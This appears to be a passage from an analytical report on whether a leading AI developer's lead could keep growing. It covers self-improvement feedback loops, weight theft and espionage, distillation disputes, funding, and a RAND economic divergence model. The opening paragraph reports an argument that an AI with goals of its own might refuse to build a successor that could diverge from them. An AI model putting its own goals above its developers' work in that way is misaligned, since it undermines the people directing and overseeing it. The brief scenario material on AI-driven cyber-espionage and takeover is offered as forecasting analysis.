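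LawAI's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI with goals of its own would have a reason not to build a more capable successor, because nobody currently has a reliable way to make sure that such a system shares its creator's goals. The argument is weaker for systems that simply carry out the research their developers assign. If it did hold, the leader might have to solve this alignment problem before it could get the full speed-up, and its rivals could use the time to catch up.

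### How strong the loop is now

Most evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main figures. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company also reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models.

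OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This figure measures how much the company uses its AI, but not how much the AI achieves. More lines of code doesn't necessarily mean more progress either, and people judge their own productivity poorly. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the estimate from Anthropic's staff.

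Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's index, and 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The calculation uses an r of 1 because both research effort and algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year. The loop then sustains itself if e is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

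To estimate the current value of e, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model came out, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. If the later one makes researchers four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, which is too little. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They also point out that research needs compute, so making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort by less than that.

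The result depends heavily on its inputs. With METR's survey figures in place of Anthropic's, the gain falls to between 2% and 4% per point. But if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates, while research effort still triples, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the 9% gain would be enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the current gain would be above 15% per point.

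In a note published by METR (2026), two team members call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data and compute, but find overwhelming evidence for none of them and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So far, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year, which suggests that any help from AI has mostly offset the growing difficulty of research.

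Automated research might also speed up progress in only a few skills. AI is probably most useful for improving algorithms whose results a computer can check quickly, and some of those have little room left to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A leader could therefore speed up briefly, then slow down until its AI learned to help with the harder parts of research. It could also get years ahead in mathematics and optimising algorithms while its lead in skills that are less easily tested barely grew.

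Even below the threshold, the loop can lengthen a lead. At 9% per point, a project gets about one and a half times as much research effort from the same staff if its researchers use models five points better than a rival's. Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were roughly five points apart in the summer of 2026. But a rival's engineers can often use the leader's released models too, so the leader's private advantage comes only from systems it has not yet released.

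## Theft, leaks and copying

Assumption 3 of the argument against a runaway leader is that discoveries spread quickly. A rival can benefit from the leader's work by stealing its weights, learning its methods from spies, former employees or published papers, or training its own models on the leader's outputs. Stolen weights give the rival a finished system that soon goes out of date, while stolen methods help it build its own systems, but only as fast as its chips allow.

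### A lead that thefts keep cutting back

Suppose a follower progresses at half the leader's pace, so it falls half a month further behind every month. Once a year it steals the leader's best model. Each theft cuts the lead to one month, the time the follower needs to get the model running. The lead then grows from one month to seven before the next theft, and averages four. (The lead here means how long ago the leader had what the follower has now.)

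If m is the lead left after each theft, g the number of months it grows per month, and T the number of months between thefts, then

peak lead = m + g × T

average lead = m + g × T ÷ 2

With m at one month and g at one half, the interval between thefts has this effect:

| Months between thefts | Peak lead in months | Average lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 7 | 4 |
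| 24 | 13 | 7 |
| 36 | 19 | 10 |

The peak lead matters for whether the leader will ever be far enough ahead to do something irreversible, but the average lead is the better estimate of the lead on a random date.

Real thefts would come at irregular intervals, which helps the leader. If a theft is equally likely on any day and happens once a year on average, the lead averages seven months instead of four, because long gaps between thefts take up more time than short ones. The lead would exceed 13 months about 14% of the time.

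The value of g depends on what the follower can do with a stolen model. If it can only run the model, it falls another month behind every month until its own research catches up with what it stole. For example, if a follower's own models always trail by six months and a theft cuts the lead to one month, the lead returns to six months after five months and stays there. One theft a year would only reduce this follower's average lag from six months to five. Repeated thefts therefore help a follower much more if it can build on the models it steals.

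### Stolen weights

A project that steals weights skips the research and the training run. It still needs enough chips to run many copies, and the weights don't give it the data, code or experienced staff to produce the next model. At the recent pace, a stolen model would not stay at the frontier for long. The median record-holder on Epoch AI's index kept first place for about seven weeks.

A theft would help a rival most just as AI begins to do AI research. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, a leader that keeps its research AI private makes 16 months of progress before a rival four months behind can start using its own. If the rival stole the system after one month, the leader would have made only four months of progress, and two projects with equal compute would then advance at the same speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects AI to speed up its own development.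 According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thinks American safety efforts would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights of a human-level AI. A leader could hardly slow down to make its system safer if a rival was already running a copy.

RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. According to *AI 2027*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, SL2 protects only against low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups, SL3 protects against insiders and the best criminal syndicates, and SL4 and SL5 are meant to withstand states. In the scenario, the leading American company is at SL2 in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by mid-year, with protection against states "barely on the horizon".

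When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard called ASL-3, designed to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers. Anthropic said the standard did not cover the most sophisticated state operations. At that level of security, the interval between thefts depends largely on how hard a major state is willing to try.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Rodriguez, in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, reports that security experts at major AI companies have told Kokotajlo much the same. Outsiders can't check these claims. Even if they are true, a company can have a spy on its staff without having lost any model weights.

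#### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It forecast that DeepCent would be about six months behind in mid-2026, which was close to the actual lag of the best Chinese models that summer.

China's leaders in the scenario believe they may be able to steal a model only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can take the current model, Agent-1, which would speed up their research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain.

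By August DeepCent is two months behind and progressing at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has a tenth of the world's compute and OpenBrain has a fifth. If DeepCent had moved at half pace since the theft, when it was one month behind, it would be four months behind by August. The gap is probably smaller partly because a spy kept reporting OpenBrain's methods. The American government catches the last spy that month, and DeepCent now has to train its own models, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

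OpenBrain's lead in time falls from six months to two, but its lead in capability grows. In early 2026, AI helps OpenBrain make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as people alone would, so a six-month lead is worth nine months of human research. Between June and August 2027 the speed-up rises from 10-fold to 25-fold, so a two-month lead is worth between 20 and 50 months. These numbers are guesses in a work of fiction, but the same calculation applies to any takeoff in which AI does the research. A theft every year or two would not keep the follower's systems nearly as good as the leader's.

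### Methods and the people who know them

Companies find it harder to protect ideas than weights. A model's weights are a very large file on guarded servers, but an employee can explain many algorithmic discoveries in a conversation. By May 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, officials are satisfied that OpenBrain's weights are safe, but they still worry about employees who go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies.

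A follower that learns the leader's methods can use them in every model it trains afterwards. Learning them doesn't give it more chips, so the difference in compute limits how far it can catch up. In the earlier example, where the leader has ten times the compute and a threefold advantage from secret methods, learning all of those methods would cut the follower's lag from 15 months to 10. The remaining lag comes from the difference in compute, so stealing more ideas couldn't reduce it.

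The lead would grow again as the leader made new discoveries. If its secret research gave it another threefold advantage within a year, the lead would return to 15 months, growing by a little under half a month each month. Threefold is a generous assumption, since the whole field gains about that much in a year by the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. With a smaller advantage, the lead would take longer to recover.

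A project with very little compute gains almost nothing from stealing secret methods. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal them from American companies, but Russia has no notable project that could use them.

Researchers who change employers spread the same knowledge legally. They also know which experiments failed, and can save the new employer from repeating them. Their knowledge of the old employer's work stops growing when they leave, so a rival has to keep hiring to stay informed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by August 2026 the two companies were too close on Epoch AI's index to rank. Money, chips and Anthropic's own research account for much of that, but OpenAI's head start in language models did not stop Anthropic from catching up. Hiring is probably a more important channel than espionage between American companies, which can hire each other's staff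 but would face prosecution for stealing weights.

Publishing a discovery gives it to everyone at once, so the follower gains nothing the leader lacks. A company can keep a method secret and still reveal that it works. OpenAI released o1-preview without showing users its full reasoning, and DeepSeek had a comparable model at most 4.3 months later. DeepSeek then published its method and weights, which made the discovery available to projects that had not reproduced it. Better security would not have hidden o1-preview's abilities, because anyone could see them by using the model.

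#### The Ding case

The best-documented recent theft of AI secrets took place at Google. According to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, an engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, but not model weights or training algorithms.

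Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Neither company is near the AI frontier. Knowing how to connect thousands of chips saves time only for a project that has that many.

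In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August a federal judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence was too weak to show that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

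Ding's convictions for stealing trade secrets stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

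The courts had to decide what Ding took and what he intended, but their rulings do not show how much time a rival gained. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, 22 months after he began copying files. That delay is several times the present lead over the best Chinese models, so known cases are a poor guide to how much rivals are stealing now.

### Whether leaks speed up with research

If AI makes research much faster, leaks could come too late to help anyone. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo claimed that leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more frequent even if progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, because secrets would still get out through human employees of companies and governments, using more or less the same internet. He thought new technology might make spying either easier or harder. He was not particularly confident in this and wanted someone to study it in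 depth.

His claim matters a great deal in the example of yearly thefts. Suppose progress becomes ten times as fast, but the follower still steals once a year and still needs a month to use what it takes. The lead still peaks at seven months, but those months now bring as much progress as 70 months did at the old pace. If the interval and the delay both shrank tenfold, the lead would peak at three weeks, again equal to seven months of progress at the old pace. If only the interval shrank, the peak would equal 16 months of progress at the old pace. To keep the lead from growing in these terms, followers would therefore have to speed up both their spying and their use of what they steal.

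Kokotajlo's main example is the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, but still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. One of the spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. It spent much of those four years finding uranium and building reactors to make plutonium.

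This supports Kokotajlo's claim for methods. A follower that steals a training method may still have to wait for chips, as the Soviet Union had to wait for plutonium. The case is much weaker evidence about weights, because stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a design, and the thief can make as many copies as their chips can run.

Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, which suggests that a leading AI project could also lose its technology to rivals. But Kokotajlo argues in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a company leaks less than a whole economy, and that spies had decades to work in the Industrial Revolution but would have only years or months in a takeoff.

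Even then, a single person could take a great deal of technical knowledge abroad. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and rebuilt its spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island. But this was about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning frame. War and a shortage of capital also held American industry back, so Britain's controls don't explain the whole delay. Still, a twenty-year delay would shrink to two years in a world moving ten times as fast, and to less than three months in one moving a hundred times as fast. Britain's failure to keep its secrets therefore doesn't show that followers would catch up quickly enough to matter in a takeoff.

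The main objection to Kokotajlo's claim is that AI could do the spying too. Human spies work at human speed, but an AI that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems could run as thousands of copies at once. In *AI 2027*, American officials realise that Agent-2 could find and exploit such weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. AI also helps the defence in the scenario, as an AI monitor detects the theft of Agent-2, though too late to prevent it.

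The leader would usually have the better AI for defending itself. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capability, so a Chinese company that had to rely on them would attack with weaker tools than the defenders had. But attackers need to succeed only once, and a state's intelligence service may have far better tools than any model its companies release.

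AI could also speed up copying, perhaps at least as much as it speeds up invention, because someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had. This would help a follower whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's. A follower with much weaker AI would study the leader's products at closer to human speed, and the leader might have replaced them by the time the follower finished.

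Automating research would reduce leaks through staff. Once AI systems make most of the discoveries, fewer employees need to know them, and the company can dismiss people it doesn't trust without losing much work. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain dismisses such people after the theft. Kokotajlo's claim therefore seems most plausible for leaks through staff and least plausible for cyberattacks, where AI could change the pace of both attack and defense.

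### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation can narrow a lead even if none of the leader's files are stolen or leaked. A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers and pick up skills without working out how the leader taught them. The follower still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it, and it can learn only from models that outsiders can use.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged". A developer without a full training process for some skill can improve very quickly by training on answers from the model that is best at it. But in most distillation, developers use a strong model to clean up and refine data they already have. By this account, distillation is more likely to help a follower catch up in particular skills than in everything.

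#### The accusations of 2026

In 2025 Anthropic announced that it would bar organisations under majority Chinese control from its services, according to Mediafax's *SUA*. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). This was one of several accusations it made against Chinese developers that year.

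In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In October, Anthropic also accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3.

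These figures come from the accuser, Anthropic, which also wants Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories and restrict their access to chips. Anthropic gives some of its evidence in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributes one campaign to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it says the timing of another fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

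The accused companies have said little about the specific charges. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, and Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common technique throughout the industry. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute the general claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

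The Chinese government has also rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also cites a claim of copying in the other direction. According to the South China Morning Post, the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

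#### How much distillation narrows the gap

If Anthropic's numbers are right, the amount a company distils from Claude seems to be a poor predictor of how good its models are. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February complaint, but the Chinese models closest to the frontier in August came from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Alibaba released its best model of the summer on 2 August, 3.4 months after the alleged campaign began. Measured by release dates, it was still 4.9 to 5.8 months behind. Nobody has shown that Alibaba used the data in that model. If it did, the largest campaign Anthropic had detected did not bring the lag below the average that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models that year.

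Even perfect distillation takes time, because the follower has to wait for the leader to release a model, then collect that model's answers, train on them and release its own. If this took 3.4 months from the leader's release, the visible lag could not be shorter than that. The true lead would also include any time the leader had used its model privately.

Followers can start distilling a new model soon after its release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours. But the lead widens again whenever the leader finishes a better model, and distillation can't start to narrow it until that model is released.

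On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new defences had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* also reports Anthropic's claim that the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If these figures hold up, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would now obtain at most a tenth as much reasoning as before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also agreed to share information about distillation. But rivals can still obtain some answers from these companies' models through third parties, whose use is hard to distinguish from other users' legitimate use.

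It is too early to tell whether the defences have lengthened the lead. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the cause could be these defences or a shortage of chips. The best evidence would be a comparison of the skills followers had reportedly been distilling, such as programming and long tasks, with those they had developed through their own training.

### Building the next model with the leader's last one

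Parker Whitfill argues that a follower could use the leader's released model to do research, and might even overtake the leader by doing so. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A fast follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill therefore doubts that recursive self-improvement would secure a leader's position, unless the leader could legally or technically stop its model from helping competitors.

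The leader can also use GPT-8, and will have had it longer. Suppose each company needs six months to build GPT-9 with GPT-8's help, and OpenAI waits two months before releasing GPT-8. The follower then finishes two months after OpenAI. To finish first, it would have to do the work in less than four months, perhaps by buying more chips with the money it had saved. If it instead had half of OpenAI's compute and needed nine months, it would finish five months after OpenAI. It might also lack the code and secret methods behind GPT-8, which access to the model would not necessarily reveal.

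Whitfill's argument therefore applies best to a well-funded rival with about as much compute as the leader. The lead over such a rival can shrink to little more than the leader's release delay, however much research the leader did earlier. A government or company that counts on self-improvement to protect its lead is assuming that it can keep its best research AI private.

A developer can make its strongest model harder to copy by using it only internally and selling weaker or more specialised ones. It can also limit what outsiders do with the models it sells. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that when Claude Fable's filters detect a request related to distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. The essay also notes that Anthropic's technical documentation describes safeguards on the development of frontier language models, which its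 public announcement did not mention. Anthropic says it is concerned that its models could speed up AI development as a whole, but such safeguards could also slow a competitor.

These limits would be hard to enforce without turning away legitimate customers, because much of AI research is ordinary programming and data analysis. They also would not stop a rival that had stolen the weights and was running the model on its own chips.

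## Selling, withholding and funding

Assumption 4 of the argument against a runaway leader is that projects must sell to stay funded and their sales help rivals catch up. Whether a leader can afford to keep its best system to itself depends on how much research the lost income would have paid for and how long investors or a parent company will fund the project instead.

### What a sale brings in and gives away

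Sales pay for chips and staff. They also give a developer data on where its model fails customers, which it can use to train a better one. A project that hides its progress may lose some of the reputation that helps a known leader attract staff and investors.

How much a project reveals by selling depends on what it sells. A developer that publishes its weights gives rivals the whole model. One that sells access over the internet reveals only the model's answers, though rivals can use them for distillation. A finished service can reveal even less. Google, for example, has made money from its search engine for more than two decades without publishing how it ranks pages.

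Withholding preserves a lead only if the secrets a project keeps are worth more than the chips it can no longer afford. Take the ratio of the leader's effective compute to a rival's, and suppose the leader stops selling while the rival carries on. Each year the ratio changes by the factor

h × (growth factor of leader's compute ÷ growth factor of rival's compute)

where h is the extra efficiency that the leader gains each year from methods it keeps secret. The lead grows if the factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

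If the rival's compute grows fivefold a year and the leader can afford only threefold growth, the lead grows only if h is above 5 ÷ 3, or 1.67. Suppose h is only 1.2, and the leader starts with three times the rival's effective compute. The ratio then falls by 28% a year, and the rival draws level after a little over three years. If the leader can't buy any new chips, the rival draws level after nine months. A project can therefore go without customers for some time, but only if someone else keeps paying for new chips.

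### How long funders can wait

Kokotajlo claimed in 2019 that even if progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, the pressure on projects to make money quickly would not rise as much. He noted that AI companies already went years without a profit, such as DeepMind, which had never made one and was losing "something like a billion dollars a year" for its parent company. He thought outside money could fund the leading project for about five years. In his sketch of a gradual takeoff, the leading companies "go quiet" early, and several receive huge investments or are taken over by the state.

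One objection is that the cost of keeping up would grow with the industry. If AI made the economy grow very fast, projects that sold their technology could reinvest the proceeds, and a backer who could afford to fund the leading project one year might be far too poor to do so a few years later. Suppose a secretive project and its rival each spend $10 billion this year. If the secretive project's budget stays the same and the rival's doubles every year, the secretive project will have an eighth of the rival's budget after three years, however patient its backers are.

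Anthropic's accounts, which the company published in October 2026 before a planned stock market listing, give a rough idea of how much it would now cost a project to hold off on selling its AI. The table combines figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
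|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| That spending as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

In early 2025 Anthropic fit Kokotajlo's description because its revenue covered only half of its compute bill. A year later, revenue was almost twice the bill, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but Anthropic did not spend $72.4 billion of that. Accounting rules made it record this amount as a loss because its valuation had risen, which made the notes that investors can convert into its shares more valuable.

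Revenue plus the operating loss gives running costs of about $17 billion for the half-year, or $34 billion a year, which is more than thirty times what DeepMind was losing when Kokotajlo wrote. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. With no revenue, that money would last nearly four years at the early 2026 rate of spending, or a little over two years if costs doubled every year. It would last somewhat longer if Anthropic stopped paying for the chips that serve its customers.

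Two years could cover an entire fast takeoff. In many runs of Davidson and Houlden's model, three years of progress take four months or less, and a company with Anthropic's reserves could stop selling for that long without needing another investor. If it stopped selling during a gradual takeoff lasting five years, it would run out of money partway through. Assumption 4 is therefore strongest in a gradual takeoff, the case its proponents had in mind, and weakest in a fast one.

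Contracts make it harder to stop selling. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had committed to $518 billion of compute that it largely cannot cancel. That is about four times its cash. A later New York Times tally, cited by The Indian Express, put the commitments at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, although some of the agreements are conditional and the final cost could be lower. Anthropic would want most of this compute for a secret project too, but if it stopped selling, it would need another way to pay for it.

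Investors could supply the money if they expected a secret project to be worth even more than one that sells. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May. That would cover almost two years of its costs at the rate of early 2026, and the round valued the company at $965 billion. But this is weak evidence that investors would support a company that had stopped selling, because Anthropic's sales were growing rapidly when they invested.

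Investors' confidence can also change quickly. In October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The same article describes a global sell-off in AI shares, as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would bring returns fast enough. A leader that relied on new funding every year would be vulnerable to such changes, even if its research was going well.

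Some of the richest backers of AI projects also compete with them. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. If a company depends on Google for money and chips, Google might be less willing to fund its lead when that lead threatens Google's own frontier project. DeepMind's parent, by contrast, had good reason to want DeepMind to win. In this respect, a project inside a rich company is better placed to withhold its models than an independent one.

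The incentive to withhold models may nevertheless grow. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centers on what it calls "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If research becomes the most valuable use of a model, chips that serve customers could be put to better use speeding up the next model. A developer might then cut back its sales to free up compute, even if it had no wish for secrecy.

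### Withholding part of what a project has

Developers can also withhold their most capable systems, or some functions of them, from most customers and sell the rest. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra much more widely, but the public version refused advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers could use Astra's full cyber functions.

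Both companies restricted access because they feared misuse. The restrictions also made it harder for rivals to study or distil the most advanced abilities, while each company could keep using its own model.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, even though most customers could not buy its strongest model for much of that time. It did not release Claude Fable 5 until June. Nobody outside the company knows how much more it would have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone, but a leader can apparently hold back its best model for a couple of months and keep growing on sales of its older ones.

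How long a leader can withhold its best model depends on how far behind its rivals are. Customers will pay for the leader's second-best model as long as rivals offer nothing better. A leader that is six months ahead can sell models up to six months behind its best and still match everyone else. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were only about three weeks apart, so neither could hold back its best general model for much longer than that without offering customers a worse product than the other.

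Restricting a release also does little to slow a rival that can make a similar advance itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in the same month. Restricting Mythos Preview could therefore keep its skills from followers who would have copied them, but not from Anthropic's nearest competitor.

### A model of two economies

If a leader does sell, the income and experience might help it more than the exposure helps its rivals, which would make its lead self-reinforcing. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) studies this possibility with a model of two economic blocs, a leader and a follower.

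Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead in AI keeps widening the gap in productivity and income until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader could force others to obey. A project that had taken over the world would presumably have a decisive economic advantage too, but a bloc could gain one without being able to take over the world.

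Each bloc in the model produces goods with capital, human workers and AI that can do any human job. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in hardware, technology quality and how widely they use AI. These gaps, together with the gap in ordinary capital, determine the gap in income. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader and the other bloc, so 0 means that the blocs are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much.

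The gap in technology, Δx, changes according to

dΔx/dt = φ + λΔx + βΔz

The left side is how fast the technology gap is growing. The terms on the right are:

- φ is the leader's head start, an advantage in innovation that comes from outside the model. It lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades.
- λ is the effect of the technology gap on itself. If λ is negative, the gap closes as the follower learns from the leader. If it is positive, the leader's better technology helps it to pull further ahead.
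- Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy.
- β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely than the follower does.

Suppose a leader with technology 28% better than the follower's, a gap of 0.25, loses its head start and learns nothing extra from deployment. The gap halves every five years if λ is −0.14, but doubles every 1.4 years if λ is 0.5. Because the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two technology levels, doubling the gap squares the ratio. In the second case, the leader's technology is therefore 1.65 times as good as the follower's after 1.4 years, 2.7 times as good after 2.8 years and more than seven times as good after 4.2 years.

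### Three ways for the gap to keep growing

Self-improving technology is the most direct route to divergence. It can make λ positive, depending on how strong the improvement is and how quickly it diffuses. AI that speeds up AI research in the leading bloc won't make λ positive if the follower learns about the results quickly enough.

Deployment can produce the same result with a negative λ. Better technology encourages people to use more AI, and wider use teaches the developer how to improve it. Let ρ be the effect of the technology gap on deployment, and let c be the effect of the deployment gap on itself, which Sytsma assumes is always negative. As long as the leader has enough hardware, the gaps widen if

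β × ρ > λ × c

If λ is −0.15 and c is −0.2, the right side is 0.03. With β and ρ both at 0.2, the left side is 0.04, so the gaps widen even though each would close on its own.

Hardware eventually limits how much AI the leader can run. It must then use some of its income to build more, which allows wider use, more learning and still more income. Let μ be the effect of the income gap on hardware, and let k, also negative, be the effect of the hardware gap on itself. If capital adjusts quickly to new opportunities, the gaps widen when

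β × μ > λ × (k + μ)

With λ at −0.15, k at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, the right side is 0.0225, so β has to be above 0.45. A chip shortage can thus protect the leader. It slows both blocs at first, but the richer bloc can pay to get past it sooner.

This last route resembles the commercial case for selling. Customers pay for the company's chips, and serving them gives it experience that helps it build better models, so a company that sells could pull ahead even if some of its discoveries leaked.

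### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing values at random from wide ranges. λ ranged from −0.30 to 0.50. β and ρ each ranged from 0 to 1, because there was no evidence to narrow them. AI productivity ranged from that of one human worker to that of 16. The top of that range allows for an AI that works around the clock, about four times a human's hours, and gets four times as much done per hour.

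Between 20% and 24% of runs converged, depending on how long the head start was and how quickly capital adjusted. About half of all runs produced an income gap of at least a hundredfold by year 20. If two blocs start level, a hundredfold gap by year 20 requires the leader's economy to grow roughly 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

In the remaining runs, about 28%, the gap grew more slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower. Sytsma still counts these runs as decisive economic advantage because the gap would eventually grow without limit if nothing changed. A government would probably not regard a 30% difference in income as decisive. The hundredfold gaps, which Sytsma analyses separately, are closer to what most people mean by "decisive".

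| What drove the gap | Runs with a hundredfold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology (λ above 0), with or without other effects | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Learning from deployment alone | 2 | Less than 1% |

Learning from deployment almost never produced a hundredfold gap on its own, because a shortage of hardware soon limited the growth of deployment. After that, the leader could keep widening its lead only by reinvesting its income.

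A longer head start mostly made the gap larger. When capital adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but the share that converged stayed close to 20%. In the model, the strength of these feedbacks determines whether a lead eventually grows or shrinks, so even a small lead will grow if they are strong enough.

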